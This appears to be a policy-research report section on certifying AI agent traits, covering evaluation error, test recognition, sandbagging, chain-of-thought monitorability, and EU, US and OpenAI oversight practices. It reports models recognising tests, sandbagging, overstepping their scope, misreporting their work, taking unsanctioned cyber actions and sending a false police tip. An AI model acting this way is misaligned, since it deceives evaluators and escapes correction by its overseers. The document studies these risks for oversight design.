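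Measurement errors can distort comparisons between model versions. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that an earlier grader flagged simulated murder about twice as often as it should have, and that the error varied between the versions being compared. In another comparison, an apparent gap of 8.3 points fell to 0.2 when the researchers measured both versions together.

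Measured safety also depends on the format of the question. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats need different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the measurement rather than a change in the model. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but does not correct this kind of bias.

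Assessors can include many of these errors in the stated limit. They can measure the grader's catch rate on known failures, count scenarios instead of variants, and test the models they compare in the same session. The resulting limit is wider but still usable. It is harder to say how confident to be in the whole argument built on it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to quantify their confidence, although trying to could improve the argument.

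### Agents that can try again

A bound on each step does not by itself limit what an agent achieves over many attempts. Evaluators sometimes divide a dangerous task, such as an agent acquiring its own servers, into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out how much assurance an all-clear record from such a test gives, which depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails.

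An agent might attempt each of a task's four milestones ten times and fail every time. If any failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

When success is rare, the chance of passing k milestones within B attempts, each with a success rate of p, is roughly:

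B × pᵏ if every failure erases all progress

(B × p)ᵏ / k! if no failure erases any

With four milestones, 100 attempts and a success rate of 0.1%, the first formula gives a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, because the agent needs four successes in a row. The second gives about 4 in a million, because the four successes can come at any point in the 100 attempts. Coding agents usually save their work to files, so an assessor who assumes that failure erases progress could badly overstate how much the tests have shown.

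### From tests to use

These formulas all assume that the model fails as often in use as it does in tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state this assumption and note that the audit does not test it. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one user to another.

The problem is worse if a model can recognise tests. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and will use it 10,000 times only if no test reveals sabotaged code. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

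| What a misaligned assistant does | What 1,000 clean tests show |
|---|---|
| Sabotages 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances | The odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000 |
| Recognises every test and behaves well in all of them | Nothing; the odds are still even |
| Cannot recognise tests and chooses the sabotage rate that suits it best | It sabotages about 1 task in 1,000, passes with a probability of 37%, and then causes about ten vulnerabilities in use |

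Testing helps a great deal in the last case, since it catches most misaligned assistants and restrains the rest. But if a misaligned assistant sometimes sees a clue that could appear only in real use, it can behave well until it sees one, and more tests make no difference. This doesn't require conscious intent. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran software that detected emissions tests and temporarily lowered emissions.

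Current models can often recognise tests when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. The model classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

These OpenAI researchers tried to make tests more representative by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing its last reply and having the new model answer instead. On all three of their measures, signs of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. The method also predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common after release better than tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Among cases where the real rate changed by at least half, it got the direction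 right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 was underestimating how often the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the live one, which the researchers consider fixable. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

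Rare disasters are harder to test for. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Replayed conversations can therefore support claims about fairly common behaviour in familiar uses, but they provide little evidence about rare catastrophes or about what a model will do with tools its predecessor never had.

For agents, the simulation also has to supply the results of tool calls, which another language model can generate. In OpenAI's test, a judge model comparing real and simulated outcomes mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model had the original code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. That is encouraging evidence for internal coding work, where the company had copies of the code, but an outside assessor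 who wants to simulate a customer's business may have nothing comparable.

### Drift after certification

Even a perfect test covers only the version tested. Customers routinely fine-tune models for their own work, and Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that this can remove safety training even when the new examples are harmless. They also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up caused surprising variation in the safety results. *SafeTune* (2026) cites several studies that found the same loss of safety training across families of open models.

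*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on mathematical reasoning rewritten in different voices made their own reasoning harder to monitor, although no example taught them to hide anything.

The software around a model, called a scaffold, can matter as much as the weights. Gringras ran 60,112 evaluations of six leading models, with and without three common scaffolds. Two scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than two points. The third, which splits a question among separate copies of the model, lowered the average by 7.3 points. On the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with this scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The scaffold often dropped the answer options when it split up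 a question, so the scores may reflect changes to the test as well as to the model's behaviour. Gringras concludes that each configuration of model and scaffold needs its own test.

The number of tests needed grows quickly when each configuration is tested separately. A model with three sizes, five effort settings and four supported scaffolds has 60 configurations, and showing that each fails no more than 0.1% of the time would take 180,000 tests without a failure. If every configuration failed slightly more often than that, about three of the 60 would still pass by luck.

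A company that hosts its own model can reduce the problem by freezing the weights, certifying a few configurations and blocking the rest. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights are public. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open models. A certificate for an original model could not sensibly cover its derivatives.

Freezing a product may not be enough either. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers' ratings of a deployed interviewing agent jumped most seven weeks after the last recorded change to the live system. The records don't show whether that change took time to have an effect, someone altered the system without recording it, or the interviewees were different.

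### Access and independence

Outside assessors usually see much less than the developer does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove that a reliable model and a compromised one can match on every check of their predictions, including accuracy and calibration, and still behave very differently in use. The theorem does not show that such pairs are common, but an assessor who sees only outputs could not rule one out.

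*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five things that developers should disclose. They should give qualified outsiders access to the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture. They should also report how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone. Outsiders cannot check the last four without the raw text. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each left out at least one item, although every item had been disclosed by at least one of them.

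Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold that text, since competitors could train their own models on it. But they can give it to a few assessors without publishing it. Davies and Bearman suggest using evaluators who work inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard assurance levels that make clear what a reader must assume to trust an audit's conclusions, with higher levels costing more.

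Outsiders can learn something even with poor access. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, the predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. For misaligned behaviour, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Limited access is therefore a serious weakness, but developers could remove much of it by agreeing to give outsiders more access. The problems of rare failures and of models recognising tests would remain.

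### Certifying the training instead

If behaviour is hard to certify, an assessor could instead certify how the developer trained the model. A standard might require that no grader saw the chain of thought, or that some training tasks rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. A model cannot change these facts by behaving well in a test.

The difficulty is getting from a good process to a good model. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how far past success should reassure someone who starts with no other information:

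chance that the next product succeeds = (n + 1) / (n + 2), after n successes in n attempts

After ten successes, the next product still has about an 8% chance of failing. Even that figure is optimistic for language models, because developers change their data and methods with every release, which makes past models weak evidence about the next. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a development method alone can support "only modest claims".

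Training data that passes a safety screen can still produce a misaligned model, so inspecting the data is not enough to certify the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict from a dataset whether fine-tuning on it will cause specific misbehaviours, such as reward hacking. It counts a rise in misbehaviour only if the rise exceeds the drift the same model shows after harmless fine-tuning. Certifiers would need a similar baseline, or they might blame the data for changes that almost any training would cause.

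A mathematical proof would certify a trait without relying on sampling or on trust in the developer's methods. *Controllable AI* (2026) argues that such guarantees hold for any mix of prompts and come with explicit conditions under which they can fail, whereas developers can overfit or game a benchmark. So far the guarantees cover single features, layers or directions inside a network, and extending them to a whole system is still a goal. A proof also requires a formal definition of the trait, and "does not delete files without permission" is hard to define formally when permission depends on what a user meant.

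Training records are more useful as an addition to behavioural tests. If a developer can show that no grader saw the model's reasoning during training, a good monitorability score is more convincing, because one possible cause of a misleading score is less likely.

### How the four traits compare

| Trait | Strongest defensible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use propensity | An upper limit on a rate, for a stated configuration and mix of tasks | Test environments that differ from live ones |
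| Planning style | A description of behaviour in the tested conditions | No level that is clearly unsafe, and strong dependence on settings |
| Transparency of reasoning | A catch rate for a named monitor on the tested behaviours | No direct measure of faithfulness |
| Absence of sandbagging | Neither kind of claim | Successful sandbagging also produces a clean result |

Tool use is the best candidate for a bounded claim. Every call leaves a record, so a program can count calls without a judge's opinion, and an assessor can sample tasks from real use. A developer could reasonably certify that an agent sends data to an unapproved service in at most 0.1% of a stated class of tasks. Such a claim is still worth making despite the 21-fold error in OpenAI's forecast, but that error is a reason to test with live or very realistic tools. It is much harder to certify that each call was needed.

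Some parts of planning style are just as easy to count, such as the share of tasks that begin with a written plan. Testers can also swap in different plans to see whether the model follows them, but both kinds of result apply only to the tasks and effort setting tested. For most buyers, a certificate would be more useful if it covered the outcome they care about, such as whether the agent stays within its permissions, and left the developer free to change how the agent plans.

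Claims about transparency should also be limited to conditions like those tested. If a monitor catches all 300 planted cases of cheating, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 1% for similar cases, but gives no limit for kinds of misconduct that weren't planted. Within the tested conditions, such a result may still hold after some later changes. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested three ways of shortening the reasoning of three models, and monitorability remained largely intact unless the text became far shorter than the original model's average. Faithfulness suffered more, mostly because the models answered less consistently, so a certificate for monitorability should not cover faithfulness.

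It is hard to certify that a model is not sandbagging. A test score is only a lower bound on ability, and more tests of the same kind don't help, because a model that consistently underperforms will score low every time. Training on demonstrations exposed hidden ability in the auditing games, but when it exposes none, the demonstrations may just have been the wrong ones. An assessor can certify the effort made, for example that the score stayed below some level after a stated amount of training by a stated team. That is useful to know before a release, but it doesn't establish the model's limits. Proving that a model is sandbagging is much easier, since a single successful elicitation can be enough.

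### A certificate that can lapse

If a language model is assessed only before release, its certificate may describe a configuration that nobody uses a month later. One-time certification gives the buyer a simple answer, but it suits products that stay the same, such as sealed mechanical parts.

A conditional certificate would name the weights, system prompt, effort setting, tools, scaffold, languages and kinds of task it covers. It would also state the limit on failures, the confidence level and the changes that would invalidate it. After a harmless fine-tune, for example, *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends repeating the safety tests in every language the model will serve, including languages absent from the new training data. Engineers in other industries already maintain a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, from early development until they retire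 the system (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

A list of changes would not catch drift that nobody declares, as with the interviewing agent. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a related problem. A company that approves changes on a test alone stops collecting the customer outcomes it could otherwise compare with the test results, so it may not notice when the test stops predicting them. The paper proposes sending a random share of the approved changes to real-world experiments anyway.

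Random checks of ordinary tasks could serve the same purpose for a certificate. If an assessor examines 3,000 randomly chosen tasks each month and the failure rate rises to 0.1%, the assessor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that month. If the rate rises only to 0.01%, the chance is 26%. Monthly checks of this size can detect a failure rate of one in a thousand quite reliably, but they are too small to detect a rate of one in a million.

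Companies would object that they change prompts and tools constantly, so a strict certificate might lapse every few days. They could scale the retest to the change, with a short set of tests for a reworded prompt and a full assessment for new weights. This is practical, but someone must judge in advance which changes are small, and Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that these judgements can be wrong. A cautious scheme would start with full retests and relax them only for kinds of change that had repeatedly made no difference.

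There also needs to be a consequence when a certificate lapses. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it or return to the certified version. But if people have already downloaded the weights, their copies will keep running after the certificate expires.

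## Existing rules and practices that come closest to certification

No regulator in the United States or the European Union issues a certificate like this for a general-purpose language model. But developers file safety reports, let government institutes test their models and sometimes hold a model back. These practices differ mainly in who can stop a release.

| Mechanism | What it involves | Who can stop a release |
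|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes or files information about the model | The developer |
| Testing | The developer or an outsider runs the model on chosen tasks | The developer, unless the law gives the tester a veto |
| Audit | An outsider checks the developer's claims or procedures against a standard | The developer, unless a law or contract requires a pass |
| Licensing | An authority has to approve the model first | The authority |

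China's rules come closest to licensing. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service can influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, officials have tested models before accepting the registration. They look mainly at the content of the answers, especially those about politics, and not at how a model plans, calls tools or behaves when it identifies a prompt as a likely test.

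### The EU code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most advanced models and goes into far more detail about these traits than US law does. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, the EU law the code is based on. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

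Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The report describes the training method and the model's capabilities and propensities. It gives the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples from each. It also explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the list of changes that would invalidate a conditional certificate.

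| Subject | What the code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and tool use | Considering both as possible sources of risk | Any limit or standard measure |
| Transparency of reasoning | Reporting facts that bear on safeguards, such as less legible reasoning | Any minimum level |
| Sandbagging | Using state-of-the-art elicitation to minimise the risk | What result would rule it out |
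| Later changes | Updating the report if, for example, further post-training materially changes the model | Which changes are material |

Constantin says the code turns monitorability reporting into a filing to the AI Office, but the code's wording is looser. It mentions reasoning that is "less legible by humans" only as an example of relevant information. A developer who read the example narrowly might report nothing about a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was readable but left out evidence. The general duty to report facts relevant to safeguards should still cover such omissions.

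The code also requires developers to describe the limits of their safety training, for instance if training on examples of bad behaviour makes later cases harder to identify. This requirement would apply to a developer who had penalised a model's admissions of cheating, as Google did in its small experiment.

The code requires testers to match the elicitation skill of people who might misuse the model and to give the model the tools it will have in use. It treats 20 business days as enough for most kinds of evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published practices with the elicitation requirement. Its examples include allowing flexible token limits in hacking tests and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, though a model that sandbags consistently will fail all five.

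Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless they searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify for the second exception, the model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks. A model could meet that condition by sandbagging. The rules on elicitation apply to these benchmarks too, but if elicitation misses the hidden ability, the model may also be exempt from the outside tests that could have found it.

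Nobody approves the report, and the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using thresholds it defines in terms of capabilities and, optionally, propensities. The AI Office receives the report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office has an interim report and considers the developer to be acting in good faith. Adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

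The European Commission can still act after a model is released. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), its powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls would begin on 2 August 2026. For signatories, the Commission intends to focus on whether they follow the code.

Under the strictest timing rule, a developer that deliberately changes a model enough to require a new report must finish the new risk assessment before the changed version goes on the market. The developer must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

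### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU code, and applies its risk assessment to some internal uses because of the risk of models circumventing oversight.

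SB 53's rules on incidents are the part of the law that comes closest to covering these traits. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Sandbagging on an ordinary test of dangerous capabilities might therefore qualify, but not in an experiment on sandbagging.

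New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced most of that text with duties modelled on California's.

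Both laws require disclosure but not approval before release. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still asked governments to strengthen public institutions so they could evaluate models before deployment.

### Government testers

UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before and after release. Both rely on developers' cooperation. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before public release. Neither institute was founded with legal power to block a release.

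UK AISI's incomplete tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that testers depend on the developer for what they can access and how early. When testers get a checkpoint early, the developer may continue post-training afterward, so the results might not describe the model that is released.

Government tests can find serious problems that a company's own assessment missed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that UK AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest involved Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project in July, a month after Anthropic had published the model's system card, so the finding came too late to inform the original assessment. UK AISI could still publish what it found, and Anthropic could respond.

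### Safety cases and staged reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal process covers more of a model's life than these rules do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

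OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model trains without internet access. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before internal use and monitors it closely while employees use it. Safeguards for external release address misuse and misalignment on a larger scale.

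An internal stage is useful because it exposes the model to real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that behaved in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole rollouts and then restored limited access. This process partly checks whether tests predict behaviour in use, though employees' tasks may differ from customers'.

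Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group made recommendations, the company's leadership could approve or reject them, and a board committee provided oversight. The process had no outside decision-maker. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, a regulator examines the operator's safety case and can withhold permission. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

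OpenAI's rules have also treated capabilities more explicitly than traits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards because it had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, but has not published a comparable threshold for monitorability or sandbagging.

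### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of its results on alignment tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human assistance. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

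A developer can therefore measure how a model tends to behave, find the result unacceptable and cancel a planned launch. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the model might have been better behaved or better at recognising tests.

Outsiders cannot tell how bad the results were, or what result would have been good enough. Failing a model for being worse than its predecessor is also a poor general rule. If a new model were exactly as well behaved as the old one, chance variation would still make it look worse on at least one of two independent tests about 75% of the time. A developer could allow a margin for this, but small declines within the margin would add up. If each model misbehaved 5% more often than the last, the tenth successor would misbehave 63% more often than the original.

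OpenAI also decides for itself which traits matter. It released GPT-6 Astra that same month, although the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping and misreporting. There may be good reasons to weigh these differently, since overstepping is harmful and lower monitorability only makes harm harder to notice. But no outside standard required either decision. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its release does not show whether further training had corrected the earlier faults or whether the model was better at hiding them.

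### Updates agreed in advance for medical devices

US rules for medical devices offer a model for products that keep changing. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" when they ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device. For AI software, the plan describes the intended updates, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application.

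Suppose a program marks possible fractures on X-rays. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a test set and keeps false alarms below a stated rate. Training the program to find tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

The fracture program differs from a general-purpose agent first in its intended use. The FDA judges the program for one purpose, while an agent might both repair software and send invoices. The effects of updating an agent are also harder to list in advance. Retraining the fracture program mainly changes which images it marks, but more reinforcement learning can change how often an agent checks its work, calls tools or reports taking a shortcut. The fracture program is also easier to test, because doctors can usually establish the correct answer for an X-ray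 and the program cannot detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

The approach would suit a narrow agent much better. A company could certify an agent that issues refunds and agree in advance that the company may reword the system prompt after 3,000 new test tasks without an unauthorised refund. The plan would not cover new weights. The EU code also requires a new assessment before a material change, but the developer doesn't agree the test with an authority beforehand.

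### Whether governments should require approval

In their *Lawfare* essay *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that AI should not become more capable if that makes it harder to scrutinize. In one incident they cite, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. An investigator would want to know whether the agent misunderstood its task, followed a user's instruction or lied to get past an obstacle, because the answer affects who is at fault. A log of the agent's actions would include the tip but perhaps not the agent's reason for sending it.

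Accountability is a better argument for keeping readable records than for requiring approval before release, because courts and regulators can use the records afterwards. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached a decision, so its stated motive would be only one piece of evidence among several.

Competition is a more direct argument for mandatory approval. A developer that delays a model for safety bears the losses alone, while a rule that binds every developer removes much of the advantage of going first. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI used this argument in a proposal for common limits. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first check would concern monitorability. Perplexity and other tests would help show when a model had reached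 a threshold. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what would count as passing.

That gap is the main reason critics give for calling certification premature. An authority approving models now would have to set pass marks for traits that assessors can't yet measure well, and developers would start training towards whatever tests it chose. Customers might also trust an approved model more than the evidence justified, and monitor it less. Supporters can reply that aviation regulators did not wait for perfect tests either, but models, unlike aircraft, may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

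Certification could also entrench large firms, because much of its cost doesn't depend on sales. If the 180,000 tests needed to certify 60 configurations cost $5 each, the total would be $900,000. That is 18% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 million and 0.009% for one that earns $10 billion. Large developers also have more influence over the standards. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules based on capability, as well as California bills on independent safety assessment (SB 813) and standards for auditors (AB 1405). It has an interest in how legislators write these rules, though its support doesn't make them bad.

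Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold and the EU code does by accepting less detailed reports from them. This leaves a gap in coverage, since a small company can fine-tune a powerful open model and remove its safety training. Thresholds based on what a model can do would close more of this gap than thresholds based on revenue, but they would put some of the burden back on small companies.

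A narrower power would fit the evidence better than full approval. An authority could block a release when tests find specified behaviour, such as deceiving the developer about completed work, without treating a pass as proof that the behaviour is absent. But this would give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour, or to train a model until the tests stop finding it. The authority would therefore need its own testers, with access to the raw reasoning and training records and enough time to use them. Current voluntary arrangements do not guarantee this.
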